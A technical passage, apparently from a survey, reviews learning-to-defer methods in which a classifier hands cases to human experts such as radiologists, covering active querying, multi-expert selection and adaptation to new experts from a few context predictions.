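In the simpler version, the candidates are pairs of a classifier and a deferral rule. The ground-truth labels already rule out every pair that keeps a case its classifier gets wrong. Two remaining pairs can differ in their final answers only where one defers and the other does not, because the same radiologist answers when both defer, and both classifiers are right when both keep the case. In each round, the radiologist therefore labels a batch of cases on which the remaining deferral rules disagree, and the algorithm removes every pair that defers a case she misread. If exactly one pair is free of errors, each round halves the region of disagreement with high probability.

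The algorithm can stall if several pairs of classifier and deferral rule make no errors. Suppose healthy and pneumonia X-rays are equally common, and a radiologist reads pneumonia correctly. The algorithm can choose between a classifier that is right on both types and one that labels everything healthy, and between a rule that defers pneumonia X-rays and one that defers nothing. The ground-truth labels rule out the always-healthy classifier paired with the rule that defers nothing. The other three pairs make no errors, but their rules disagree on every pneumonia X-ray. The radiologist's correct readings never eliminate any of these pairs, so the algorithm keeps requesting readings of pneumonia X-rays without making progress.

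These readings are wasted because any of the three pairs would work. Readings are also wasted wherever the classifier and the radiologist are both right, which can be most cases.

### Learning the expert's error boundary first

Charusaie and colleagues' other algorithm, Disagreement on Disagreements, avoids the stalling by learning only where the expert errs. Its candidates are functions $f$ that output 1 for cases the expert gets wrong and 0 for the rest. The algorithm has two stages:

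1. It asks the expert about random cases on which the remaining candidates disagree, removes every candidate that an answer contradicts, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds.
2. It uses a remaining candidate to fill in the expert's correctness on a large set of cases with ground-truth labels, and picks a classifier and a deferral rule that together make no errors on this set.

A correct reading is now informative too, because it rules out every candidate that predicted an error. The second stage resembles Hemmer and colleagues' artificial predictions, except that the expert's real answers come from cases selected for labeling.

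The algorithm also assumes that one of the candidates matches the expert's errors exactly. The image must then fully determine whether the radiologist is correct. This assumption fails if the radiologist's accuracy depends on medical records that the system lacks, or if the radiologist's readings vary by chance.

Under both assumptions, the number of expert predictions needed for a deferral loss of at most $\epsilon$ is

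$$n_l = O\Big(d(D)\;\Theta\;\log\!\big(\tfrac{\Theta}{\delta}\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)\;\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\Big)$$

Here $d(D)$ is the VC dimension of the candidates and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. The disagreement coefficient $\Theta$ measures the size of the region where candidates disagree, relative to their distance from the truth. In the blur example, thresholds within $t$ of the true one disagree on a range of width $2t$, so $\Theta$ is 2.

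If everything except $\epsilon$ stays fixed, the number of expert predictions required is of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$, ignoring a much smaller factor. The bound for a random sample is of order $(1/\epsilon^2)\log(1/\epsilon)$. Tightening the tolerance $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the first quantity but multiplies the second by 200. The reduction applies only to expert predictions, because the number of ground-truth labels required is still of order $(1/\epsilon^2)\log(1/\epsilon)$.

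This comparison exaggerates the benefit of choosing cases, because the bound for random samples does not assume that an error-free pair exists. If one does, random sampling needs only about $1/\epsilon$ cases, up to a logarithmic factor. In the blur example, it needed about 300 readings for a precision of 0.01, whereas $(1/\epsilon^2)\log(1/\epsilon)$ is about 46,000.

The benefit of choosing cases also depends on how the expert's errors are distributed. Suppose the radiologist misreads only X-rays whose blur scores fall in a band 0.01 wide, which could lie anywhere. A correct reading rules out only the bands that contain that score, so finding the right one can take about a hundred evenly spaced readings. Random sampling has a 95% chance of finding it within 300. Choosing the cases therefore reduces the number of readings by a factor of three, compared with about forty in the threshold example.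 A good radiologist with one narrow weakness is closer to this example than to the threshold one.

*Disagreement on Disagreements* also ignores the classifier when it selects cases. If the classifier were always right on X-rays with a blur score above 0.8, the last three readings in the table would serve no purpose, because they only locate the threshold more precisely in that range. In *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026) use the term decision redundancy for observations that have little value because they refine an estimate without changing who should answer.

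### The synthetic test

Charusaie and colleagues tested the algorithm in one very small experiment. Each case is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The label is always 1 above 0.3 and a coin toss below. The expert is always wrong above 0.3 and always right below, so a perfect system answers 1 above 0.3 and defers the rest. The candidate classifiers and deferral rules are 100 randomly drawn half-spaces, which on a line are thresholds.

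Averaged over 1,000 random training sets, Disagreement on Disagreements needed fewer expert predictions than separate or joint training to reach a similar error. The paper shows this in a graph but doesn't give a number for the reduction. The task is essentially the blur example, and about seven well-chosen answers can identify one of 100 thresholds. The experiment therefore confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but provides no evidence about images or human experts. The paper did not include the algorithm in its CIFAR-10 experiments and leaves practical versions to future work.

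One-dimensional tests also make active learning look better than it is, because a boundary on a line is a single point. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that asks an always-correct expert whenever a new case falls outside the regions it has already mapped. The paper's bound on the total cost after $T$ cases grows as $(\log T)^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the embedding. For 10,000 cases, $\log T$ is about 9, so $(\log T)^d$ exceeds the number of cases once $d$ reaches 5, and a ResNet-18 embedding has 512 dimensions. The bound may be pessimistic for real data, since longer embeddings reduced the cost in the paper's experiments.

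### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, the system has to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask about. DeSalvo and colleagues developed an algorithm for this, mainly for separate training. The trained classifier counts as one of the $n_e$ experts, and the training examples arrive one at a time with their ground-truth labels. For each example, the algorithm

1. draws one expert $k$ at random, each with probability $1/n_e$;
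2. computes a query probability $p$ from the disagreement among the remaining deferral rules;
3. asks the expert with probability $p$, and gives any answer a weight of $n_e/p$;
4. removes every rule whose weighted loss so far exceeds the lowest one by more than a slack $\Delta$.

The query probability is the largest difference between any two remaining rules $r$ and $r'$ in the part of the surrogate loss that belongs to expert $k$:

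$$p = \max_{r,\,r'} \big\{\ell(r,x,k) - \ell(r',x,k)\big\}$$

With the logistic loss, $\ell(r,x,k)$ is the negative logarithm of the share that rule $r$ gives to expert $k$, scaled down so that losses stay between 0 and 1.

Suppose the experts are two radiologists and the classifier, and the scaling divides every loss by 4.6. On one X-ray, the remaining rules give radiologist A shares between 0.30 and 0.60. The unscaled losses are 1.20 and 0.51, a difference of 0.69, so if the algorithm draws her, it asks her with probability 0.69/4.6, or 15%. Her answer gets a weight of 3/0.15, or 20, to make up for similar cases in which the algorithm did not ask her. On another X-ray, the shares range only from 0.50 to 0.52, so the probability is below 1%.

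The algorithm queries at most one expert per example, which is enough because the loss has a separate term for each expert, so one expert's answer is useful without the others'. The weights make the estimated loss correct on average. DeSalvo and colleagues draw the experts with equal probability because this gives the best worst-case guarantee. One draw in three therefore goes to the classifier, even though the ground-truth label already shows whether the classifier is right. A developer could instead check the classifier on every example and draw only among the radiologists.

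DeSalvo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm never removes the best available rule. After $T$ examples, the surrogate loss of the learned rule exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most $2\Delta$, which shrinks roughly as $n_e/\sqrt{T}$. The expected number of queries is at most

$$4\,\theta K\Big(\mathcal{E}^*\,T + O\big((n_e+1)\sqrt{T\log(|R|\,T/\delta)}\big)\Big)$$

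where $|R|$ is the number of candidate rules, $\theta$ is another disagreement coefficient, $K$ is a constant that depends on the loss, and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is the lowest surrogate loss any candidate achieves. If $\mathcal{E}^*$ is zero, the number of queries grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithm, and a refined analysis lowers this to $\log T$. Otherwise, the bound contains a term that grows in proportion to $T$.

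The analysis assumes that at least one expert is right on every case. But with the logistic loss, $\mathcal{E}^*$ can be zero only if no two experts are ever right on the same case, because two experts cannot both have a share of 1. When two are right, the loss before scaling is at least $2\log 2$, or about 1.39. Radiologists agree on most X-rays, so the bound for their hospital would include the proportional term. Even if $\theta$ and $K$ were both 1, the bound would exceed one query per example once $\mathcal{E}^*$ passed 0.25, which would make it uninformative because the algorithm never makes more than one query per example.

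### The measured savings

DeSalvo and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten public datasets with 2 to 26 classes, including phishing websites and handwritten digits. For each class, they simulated one expert who is always right on that class and guesses on the others. The comparison method queries every expert on every example. The budgeted algorithm reached about the same accuracy with roughly 35% to 40% of the queries on the six two-class datasets and less than 30% on the other four. DeSalvo and colleagues call these percentages reductions in their results section, but the figures must be the share of queries that remains, because a 35% to 40% reduction with two experts would leave more than one query per example.

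Most of the reduction in queries comes from the limit of one query per example. Compared with asking every expert, asking one random expert about each example would cut queries to 50% with two experts, 33% with three, 10% with ten and 4% with 26. On the two-class datasets, the query probabilities cut the remaining queries by another 20% to 30%. The experiments had no baseline that asks one random expert per example, so they don't show whether selecting by disagreement is better than asking less often.

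With 26 experts, the algorithm may not have eliminated any rules. Two rules can differ by at most 1 in expected loss. If the slack follows the theory, with 2,048 candidates and a 5% chance of failure, it stays above 1 for about the first 250,000 examples, and the dataset with 26 classes has only 20,000.

The savings are also measured against a large total. With 10,000 examples and two experts, 35% to 40% still means 3,500 to 4,000 predictions from each. That may be acceptable for a language model, but a radiologist who reads fifty cases a day would need at least 70 working days.

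Lai and colleagues select experts less evenly. Their system, SaveRouter, chooses which of several language models should answer a query. To collect training data, it sorts the queries into groups and scores each model $m$ on each group $g$ by

$$a_{gm} = \tilde\mu_{gm} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(\sum_j n_{gj}+1\big)}{\max(n_{gm},1)}}$$

The first term is the model's estimated quality on the group. The second is a bonus, scaled by a constant $\beta$, that shrinks as the number of observations $n_{gm}$ grows. SaveRouter therefore tends to choose models that seem good or that it has rarely tried. On four benchmarks, it used about 33% to 41% of the possible feedback, and its quality was competitive or better.

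DeSalvo and colleagues warn that algorithms that reward accurate answers may keep querying the best expert and learn too little about the others. SaveRouter reduces this risk by trying every available model in a group before it applies the score. Clever selection accounts for only part of SaveRouter's saving. Two existing routing methods kept 99% of their accuracy with only 30% and 60% of the feedback, which suggests that much of the complete data is redundant.

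### Experts who err by chance

Bisection relies on every answer. If chance reverses 10% of the radiologist's results, she sometimes misreads a clear X-ray or gets a blurred one right. All seven answers then fit the true threshold only 48% of the time, and an early misleading answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half. Disagreement on Disagreements has the same weakness, because one chance error can remove the true error boundary from the candidates. Charusaie and colleagues expect that they can extend their theory to imperfect candidates, but they do not do so.

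If the radiologist reads five similar X-rays at each step and the algorithm uses her majority answer, the chance of any wrong turn falls to about 6%. This takes 35 readings, still far fewer than 300. But her accuracy probably declines gradually as X-rays get more blurred, so her answers would be least consistent near the boundary, where the algorithm selects most of its X-rays. DeSalvo and colleagues' algorithm tolerates noise better because it removes a rule only when the accumulated evidence against that rule exceeds the slack.

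Studies with real people suggest that the cases worth deferring can be hard to recognise. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that humans were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Combining the two raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, partly because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of human raters were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 items. Perfect routing would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but none of the tested methods improved it consistently across tasks. Neither result comes from a test of selective querying, but choosing better cases to label cannot help a system identify where humans do better if nothing it observes distinguishes those cases.

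### Samples that no longer represent the cases

Labels on chosen cases give a biased estimate of the expert's accuracy. In the bisection table, the radiologist reads four of seven X-rays (57%) correctly, but she is right on 85% of the whole collection. A per-class accuracy table built from such readings would greatly understate her accuracy. The semi-supervised methods that estimate expert correctness would also start from a sample in which errors are much too common.

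DeSalvo and colleagues' weights correct for this, but they can become very large. If the radiologist is asked about the X-ray with shares between 0.50 and 0.52, her answer counts as much as about 350 ordinary ones, so one chance error could distort the estimate. Weighting can't correct a sample chosen by bisection, because most X-rays have no chance of being selected. Lai and colleagues instead pull each group's estimate towards a model shared by all groups, more strongly when the group has few observations.

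As a simple precaution, the developer can use part of the label budget for a random sample of cases. The expert's labels on these cases give an unbiased estimate of the expert's accuracy, and the developer can also use them to test the finished system.

### Asking people in rounds

DeSalvo and colleagues' algorithm updates its rules after every example. This is practical when the expert is a language model, but a radiologist would rather read a batch of X-rays in one sitting. Batches require more readings in total because all the X-rays in a batch must be chosen before any of them is read. To locate the blur threshold to within 0.01, the radiologist would need 99 evenly spaced readings in one round, 20 in two rounds of ten, 12 in three rounds of four, or 7 one at a time. Two or three rounds therefore achieve most of the reduction in readings, which fits Charusaie and colleagues' suggestion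 that a new hospital interact with each radiologist for a few rounds.

Active learning also usually assumes that the annotator is always available and always right, and that every label costs the same. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) questions these assumptions and accounts for the annotator's mood and fatigue. Fatigue is a particular problem for deferral. A radiologist may tire in a session of mostly borderline X-rays and make errors that she would not make in ordinary work, and the system would then learn the wrong pattern of errors.

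The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that active selection of cases and annotators outperformed random selection in the crowdsourcing studies it covers. It also recommends spreading the work to avoid overloading the same annotators. But crowdsourcing aims to find the correct label, so a free annotator can replace a busy one, whereas a deferral system needs predictions from one particular expert.

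As of late 2026, no published test appears to have had a real expert label cases chosen by a deferral system. Recent work with real annotations uses existing records. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) evaluates deferral on Collab-CXR, a public dataset with human expert annotations, and finds that the usual two-stage method performs worse than a variant that can give AI guidance to the expert. *DeferredSeg* (2026), which defers parts of medical images, uses stored clinician annotations in place of live corrections. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* combines stored human labels for CIFAR-10 images to create three artificial experts and adds noise.

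Researchers could use such records for a first realistic test by hiding the expert's answers and revealing only those the algorithm requests. Comparing the results with those from the same number of randomly chosen answers would show whether selection helps when the errors follow human patterns. This test would not capture fatigue or the effect of a session full of difficult cases. To measure those, researchers would need experts to label the chosen cases live.

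## Adapting to a new expert from a few demonstrations

Choosing cases well reduces the number of readings a hospital needs from one radiologist, but the hospital must repeat the process for each new radiologist. Even Hemmer and colleagues' semi-supervised method, which needs only about a dozen readings, requires the developer to fit a new expertise predictor, generate new artificial predictions and train a new deferral system each time.

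Population methods avoid this retraining by fitting one deferral rule to many experts. The rule takes as input the new case and a context set of the available expert's past predictions. When another radiologist comes on duty, the hospital replaces the context set and leaves the networks unchanged. Tailor and colleagues suggest that a radiologist could supply her context set by diagnosing a few historical cases before her shift.

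### A deferral score that depends on the expert

Tailor and colleagues start from the usual optimal rule and add the expert $e$. The system should defer exactly when

$$P(m=y \mid x, e) \;\geq\; \max_k P(y=k \mid x).$$

Only the left side depends on the expert, so an X-ray that should go to one radiologist may have to stay with the classifier when a weaker radiologist is on duty.

The network therefore has one set of class scores for everyone and a deferral score $g_\perp(x,\psi_e)$, where $\psi_e$ is a list of numbers that describes the expert. For each training example, the loss adds up Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss over the experts who labelled it:

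$$\ell = \sum_{e} \Big[-\log s_y(x,\psi_e) \;-\; \mathbb{1}\{m_e=y\}\,\log s_\perp(x,\psi_e)\Big]$$

The shares $s$ come from a softmax over the class scores and this one expert's deferral score, so other experts' scores do not affect them. The network has a single deferral output however many experts there are. Different examples can also have predictions from different experts.

The description $\psi_e$ could consist of recorded facts, such as years of practice and certifications. Someone who knows the field would have to choose these facts, so Tailor and colleagues compute $\psi_e$ from the context set instead:

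1. The image network converts each image in the context set into an embedding.
2. A linear layer converts the ground-truth label and the expert's prediction into numbers, which join the embedding.
3. A small network, the context encoder, turns each of these combinations into 128 numbers, and the average over the whole context set is $\psi_e$.

The average can record, for example, that an expert does well on one class and badly on another. But it is the same for every new case, so it has to contain everything that might matter for any of them. Tailor and colleagues therefore also tested a version with cross-attention, which computes a new description for each case and gives more weight to images in the context set that resemble that case.

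Suppose a radiologist has read twenty X-rays, twelve of them correctly. Five of the twenty resemble the new X-ray, and she read all five correctly. Her overall record is 60%. If cross-attention puts 80% of the weight on the five similar images, her weighted record is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7/15, or 89%. With a classifier that is right on 70% of such X-rays, the first figure favours keeping the case and the second favours deferring it. (The real encoder averages learned numbers, not a count of correct readings, but the weights have the same effect.)

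### Fine-tuning as an alternative

Tailor and colleagues also tried a method without a context encoder. They first trained an ordinary deferral system for the average expert, replacing the indicator in the surrogate loss with the fraction of experts who were right on the image. When a new expert arrived, they adjusted the last layer with up to twenty training steps on the context set.

Fine-tuning the average-expert system makes training faster but adaptation slower than using a context encoder. On one graphics card, a pass through the training data took 40 seconds for the average-expert system and 149 seconds with the context encoder. Predictions for 5,000 images took 248 seconds with fine-tuning and 15 seconds with the encoder. But the test drew a new expert for every eight images, so each adaptation took about 0.4 seconds. For a hospital where the radiologist changes once per shift, this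 delay does not matter, so the choice depends on accuracy.

Fine-tuning has the advantage when an expert has no context set, because the system continues to treat her as average. The context encoder has no guaranteed behaviour in this case. In a test on CIFAR-10 without a context set, it left nearly 99% of cases to the classifier. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, and it is if an unknown expert would probably do worse than the classifier. But if almost every radiologist in the population reads a certain kind of X-ray better than the classifier, the average-expert system is the better fallback.

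### Tests with unseen experts

A small simulation shows how treating every expert as average fails. The cases form three clusters. Two contain a single class each, and the third is an even mixture, so the classifier can only guess there. Three experts are right on 1%, 80% and 95% of all cases. Their average is 59%, slightly better than guessing. The average-expert system used the same deferral boundary for all three, so it deferred too much to the worst expert and too little to the best. The system with the context encoder, given sixty past predictions, deferred nothing to the worst expert and the whole third cluster to the best.

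In the image experiments, Tailor and colleagues trained on ten synthetic experts and then replaced five of them with new ones. Each expert was always right on a few classes. On the others, it gave the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise guessed. The experts are specialists when $p$ is low and nearly identical when it is high. The context sets contained 50 images each for CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, and 140 for HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesions.

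Both adaptive systems made better deferrals than the average-expert system when the experts were specialists, and the context encoder did better than fine-tuning. As expected, the advantage shrank as the experts became more alike. It also depended on how many cases the system could defer. When deferrals were capped, the context encoder did as well as the average-expert system on traffic signs and skin lesions only when the experts differed most.

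The experts' accuracy on deferred cases improves more than system accuracy does. On CIFAR-10, each expert specialized in only one of the ten classes. If the classifier is 90% accurate on every class, sending the expert's class to the expert raises system accuracy by just one percentage point.

Cross-attention also helped in a test where the experts' strengths were narrower than the classes. The system sorted CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 superclasses, and each expert was always right on 12 of the 100 subclasses, three in each of four superclasses. The context set recorded only the superclasses, so the system had to infer from the images which subclasses each expert was good at. The version with attention was more accurate than the averaging version, and clearly more accurate than fine-tuning.

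These systems need few predictions from a new expert but many from the original experts. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, all ten experts labelled each of the 45,000 training images, giving 450,000 predictions. At fifty images a day, each expert would need 900 working days. Compared with training a separate system for each expert, this approach reduces labelling only from the eleventh expert onward, with each new expert providing 50 predictions instead of 45,000.

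### Filling in the training experts' predictions

Ramgolam and colleagues generate most of the training experts' predictions artificially, so fewer have to be collected at the start. They fit a single model to all ten experts, whereas Hemmer and colleagues' method could generate predictions for only one expert at a time. The model takes an image and an expert's context set, and estimates whether that expert would be correct on the image.

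The model uses embeddings from a large image network that is trained on the ground-truth labels and then frozen. An attention-based encoder processes the context set. The loss sums two terms for each expert, one for the images the expert has labelled and one, taken from FixMatch, for the others. Because the model uses the same weights for all experts, what it learns about one expert's errors can improve its estimates for another who makes mistakes on similar images.

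The trained model then generates artificial predictions for every expert on every training image, as Hemmer and colleagues' method does. Tailor and colleagues' system trains on these predictions and later uses the same encoder to represent new experts.

Each of the ten synthetic experts is always right on about four fifths of the classes and always wrong on the rest. The label budget ranged from 2 to 250 predictions per class, or 20 to 2,500 per expert on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Fashion-MNIST has small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and GTSRB has pictures of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The table gives system accuracy in percent for small budgets.

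| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels per expert | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Classifier alone | 90.4 | 76.3 | 74.8 |
| Experts alone | 82.0 | 82.0 | 86.9 |
| Average-expert system | 91.8 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.5 | 85.8 | 91.6 |
| Context encoder, averaging | 93.2 | 89.1 | 92.9 |
| Context encoder, attention | 93.1 | 88.8 | 92.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the ten experts provided 1,000 predictions in total, and the system reached 89.1%, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone. Ramgolam and colleagues report that these results are close to those of the same system trained on complete expert predictions. They also state that 50 labels per expert close most of the gap, although the nearest budgets they list for the ten-class datasets are 40 and 60.

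A system that treats all experts as average achieves most of the gain over the classifier. On CIFAR-10, it gains 9.5 points, and adapting to individual experts with the context encoder adds another 3.3. On GTSRB, the figures are 15.4 and 2.7. A hospital whose radiologists have similar strengths might therefore do almost as well with the simpler system.

The classifier is also deliberately weak, for the same reason as in Charusaie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. Ramgolam and colleagues' method already includes a larger network, which supplies the embeddings for the artificial predictions. In practice, a developer would use that network as the classifier too, and the gain from deferral would be much smaller than 12.8 points. The network's embeddings also separate the classes well, which makes it easy to predict errors that depend only on the class.

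The evaluation used five experts from the training population and five unseen ones. Ramgolam and colleagues state that the strong results hold for both groups, but they don't report separate accuracies. The unseen experts may also have been very similar to the training experts, because each expert's set of strong classes overlaps with the next one's in a cyclic pattern. If each set starts one class after the last, ten experts cover all ten possible sets of eight neighbouring classes, and an unseen expert built in the same way would duplicate one from training.

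### Weak and inconsistent experts

Deferral lowered system accuracy when the experts were poor. The next table shows the change in accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, compared with the classifier alone.

| Classes each expert gets right | Attention | Averaging | Fine-tuning | Average-expert system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | −3.6 | −0.9 | −12.3 | −11.8 |
| 5 of 10 | +4.9 | +4.4 | −4.1 | −3.8 |
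| 8 of 10 | +12.7 | +12.9 | +9.4 | +9.3 |

The optimal rule would never lose accuracy this way, because it defers only where the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. The losses must come from wrong estimates of the experts, or from a classifier that joint training made worse. Adapting to the individual expert reduces the losses considerably, but even the attention version is 3.6 points below the classifier. Few radiologists are right on only a fifth of cases, but the result matters for any kind of case on which the classifier is much better than the experts.

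The method also needs a clean set of initial labels, which is a more serious restriction for hospitals. Ramgolam and colleagues explain that an expert must be consistently right or consistently wrong on each type of image, because a few chance errors in such a small set can greatly reduce accuracy. They contrast this with Nguyen and colleagues' hidden-variable method, which handles noisy annotations by using more data.

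Real experts would often violate this condition. Suppose a radiologist is right on 85% of cases in each of ten classes and has read two cases from each. On average, three of her twenty readings are wrong, and there is only a 4% chance that all are right. The model would probably treat her as weak in two or three classes, although she is equally good at all ten.

### Describing an expert without naming the classes

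The method in *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2026) requires no expert predictions on the training images beyond the context sets. The paper is the published version of *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, which first appeared in February 2025. The revised text explains why earlier population methods can fail on experts who differ from the training population.

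A learned encoder can tie its decisions to particular classes. Suppose all the training radiologists read pneumonia better than fluid in the lungs and differ only in overall skill. The deferral rule can then do well in training by sending pneumonia X-rays to anyone with a good overall record. Now suppose a new radiologist is excellent on fluid but poor on pneumonia. Her context set contains this information, but nothing in training forced the encoder to use it, so the system may still send her pneumonia X-rays.

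Strong and colleagues replace the learned description with an estimate of the expert's accuracy on each class. If she has read $n_k$ context images of class $k$ and got $t_k$ right, the estimate is

$$\mu_k = \frac{a_k + t_k}{a_k + b_k + n_k}$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ act as imaginary correct and wrong readings. With one of each, this is the remedy for small samples used with the per-class accuracy table, and six correct readings out of six give 88%. A hospital can also set $a_k$ and $b_k$ from prior knowledge, such as the radiologist's own assessment of her skills, and real readings gradually outweigh it. The same calculation gives a variance, which is larger when there are fewer readings.

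The deferral rule then receives six numbers, without the names of the classes:

- the classifier's probabilities for its own top class and for the expert's best class;
- the expert's estimated accuracy on the classifier's top class, with its variance;
- the expert's estimated accuracy on her best class, with its variance.

Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a 60% probability of pneumonia, and the radiologist's best class is pneumonia, with six out of six cases read correctly. The six numbers are 0.60, 0.60, 0.88, 0.012, 0.88 and 0.012. They are the same for an X-ray with a 60% probability of fluid and a radiologist whose best class is fluid, with the same record. A rule trained only on pneumonia specialists will therefore treat the fluid specialist correctly. If the fluid specialist instead gets the pneumonia X-ray, to which the classifier gives a 30% probability of fluid, and she has read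 only three of six pneumonia cases correctly, the numbers are 0.60, 0.30, 0.50, 0.028, 0.88 and 0.012. From these, the rule can detect that her best class is not the most likely diagnosis.

Strong and colleagues prove that consistently renaming the classes never changes their method's decision. The optimal rule shares this property, but Tailor and colleagues' encoder does not, in general. The tradeoff is that the six numbers leave out the expert's accuracy on all but two classes. They also can't represent differences within a class, such as a radiologist's lower accuracy on blurred images.

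### Training from context sets alone

The usual surrogate loss requires knowing whether the expert is correct on each training image. Strong and colleagues derive a substitute for this information from her estimated accuracies. According to Paper Notes, a site with machine-written summaries of papers, a training image counts in favour of deferring only if its true class is the expert's best class, and its weight is her estimated accuracy minus a multiple of the standard deviation. If she has read six out of six images correctly and the multiple is one, the weight is 0.88 − 0.11, or 0.77. More correct readings would raise the weight, so the system relies less on experts it knows little about.

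If this description is accurate, a system trained perfectly on the loss would almost never defer under the usual comparison of scores. For a given X-ray, the average weight on deferral is the probability of the expert's best class multiplied by a number no greater than 1, so it can't exceed the highest class probability. A developer would have to lower the threshold for deferral. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the published comparison, because its scores summarise system accuracy over all thresholds.

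The table lists these scores, multiplied by 100, as Paper Notes reports them. The scores are for experts whose accuracy varies strongly between classes, except in the last row, where the labels come from real people. "Familiar" experts are new individuals from the training population, and "unfamiliar" experts have a different pattern of strengths.

| Dataset | Experts | Strong and colleagues | Tailor and colleagues, attention | Tailor and colleagues, averaging |
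|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | familiar | 80 | 78 | 78 |
| HAM10000 | unfamiliar | 77 | 73 | 73 |
| Blood cells | familiar | 81 | 78 | 77 |
| Blood cells | unfamiliar | 80 | 74 | 74 |
| ImageNet-16H | unfamiliar | 66 | 61 | 63 |

The new method leads everywhere, and on the two medical datasets its lead is about twice as large with unfamiliar experts as with familiar ones. Its scores drop by one to three points with unfamiliar experts, while those of the older systems drop by three to five. This supports the explanation about class names. All methods scored about the same with experts whose accuracy was steadier across classes.

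Among the tests of population methods described here, only the one on ImageNet-16H, the collection of distorted photographs with human classifications, used real people's answers. The lead in that test over the better of Tailor and colleagues' versions was three points. The preprint's first version reported larger relative gains for unseen experts, 4% to 28% over the next best method, but on a different group of datasets and in settings with very diverse experts.

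### What each method needs

The three methods differ much more in what they require from the training experts than in what they require from a newcomer.

| Method | Predictions from each training expert | Predictions from each newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Tailor and colleagues | one per training image (45,000 on CIFAR-10) | 50 to 140 |
| Ramgolam and colleagues | 20 to 2,500 on CIFAR-10 | 50 |
| Strong and colleagues | a context set (120 on the blood-cell images) | a context set |

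In Ramgolam and colleagues' smallest setting, a newcomer has to provide more predictions than each of the experts who trained the system. On the blood-cell images, Strong and colleagues' method would need 1,200 predictions in total from ten experts, while Tailor and colleagues' would need about 120,000 because each expert would have to provide predictions for all 11,959 training images. Bary and colleagues' conformal framework can also accept a new expert without retraining once she has labelled an assessment set, but they leave experts with no past predictions to future work.

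Fifty predictions spread over ten classes give five per class. That is enough to recognise a synthetic specialist who is always right on one class and nearly always wrong elsewhere, but differences in human accuracy are usually smaller. An expert who is right on 85% of a class has a 44% chance of getting all five right, and one who is right on 70% has a 17% chance.

Strong and colleagues' theory gives an idea of how many readings a reliable profile takes. To identify the expert's best class among $K$ with a failure chance of at most $\delta$, it is enough to have

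$$n \;\geq\; \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2}\Big(\frac{2}{\Delta}\Big)^2$$

readings per class, where $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy between her best and second-best class. For eight classes, a 5% failure chance and a difference of 20 points, this is 289 per class, or about 2,300 in total. The bound is cautious, and mistaking the second-best class for the best often does little harm. Still, the 120 blood-cell predictions amount to only 15 per class, for which the bound guarantees the right answer only if the difference is at least 88 points.

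The context set also has to be recent, as Tailor and colleagues advise, because it describes the expert only as they were when it was collected. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that Tailor and colleagues' method and *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* still treat each expert's performance as constant.

### When the newcomer resembles nobody in training

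Tailor and colleagues' approach assumes that the new expert comes from the same population as the training experts. Even if that is true, ten experts are a small sample. If one radiologist in ten has a certain pattern of errors, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten training radiologists has it. With twenty, the chance is still 12%.

If a new expert shows a pattern that was absent in training, the outcome depends on the method. A learned encoder may map her context set to the nearest familiar type of expert and defer to her accordingly, without any sign of error. Ramgolam and colleagues' system has the same weakness because it trains the same kind of deferral rule, and artificial predictions add no new types of expert. Fine-tuning starts from the average expert, so after only a few steps the result is still close to that average, which may not describe her at all.

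Strong and colleagues' method covers one important kind of unfamiliar expert, whose strengths have the same structure as those of the training experts but lie in different classes. Its guarantee requires that the classifier's probabilities and the expert's accuracies be permuted across classes in the same way. The guarantee no longer applies if a new hospital has both an expert with different strengths and images on which the classifier is less reliable. The method also does not cover a radiologist whose errors depend on something other than the class, such as image quality, even if her context set is large.

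Cross-attention could in principle detect that an expert has trouble with blurred X-rays, because it compares the new X-ray with the images she misread. But the network learns from the training experts which similarities matter. If none of them had trouble with blurred images, training would not have taught it to give extra weight to blurred images in the context set.

A hospital can guard against the worst failures by holding back some of the newcomer's readings and checking whether the system predicts her errors on them. With 25 readings, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so this check would reveal a radiologist who is far worse than the system estimates but miss a moderate difference. Until she has read more cases, the hospital could defer to her only on cases where her estimated advantage over the classifier is large.

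## How much expert labelling is saved

Studies of methods that train on few expert predictions report saving roughly 60% to 99.7% of the labels. These percentages are comparable only if the finished systems perform equally well, and the studies measure performance differently. Hemmer and colleagues express system accuracy as a share of what the same algorithm reaches with complete expert predictions. Nguyen and colleagues average accuracy over all levels of coverage, and Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF lowers the cost of misclassification by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

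### Accuracy kept and gain kept

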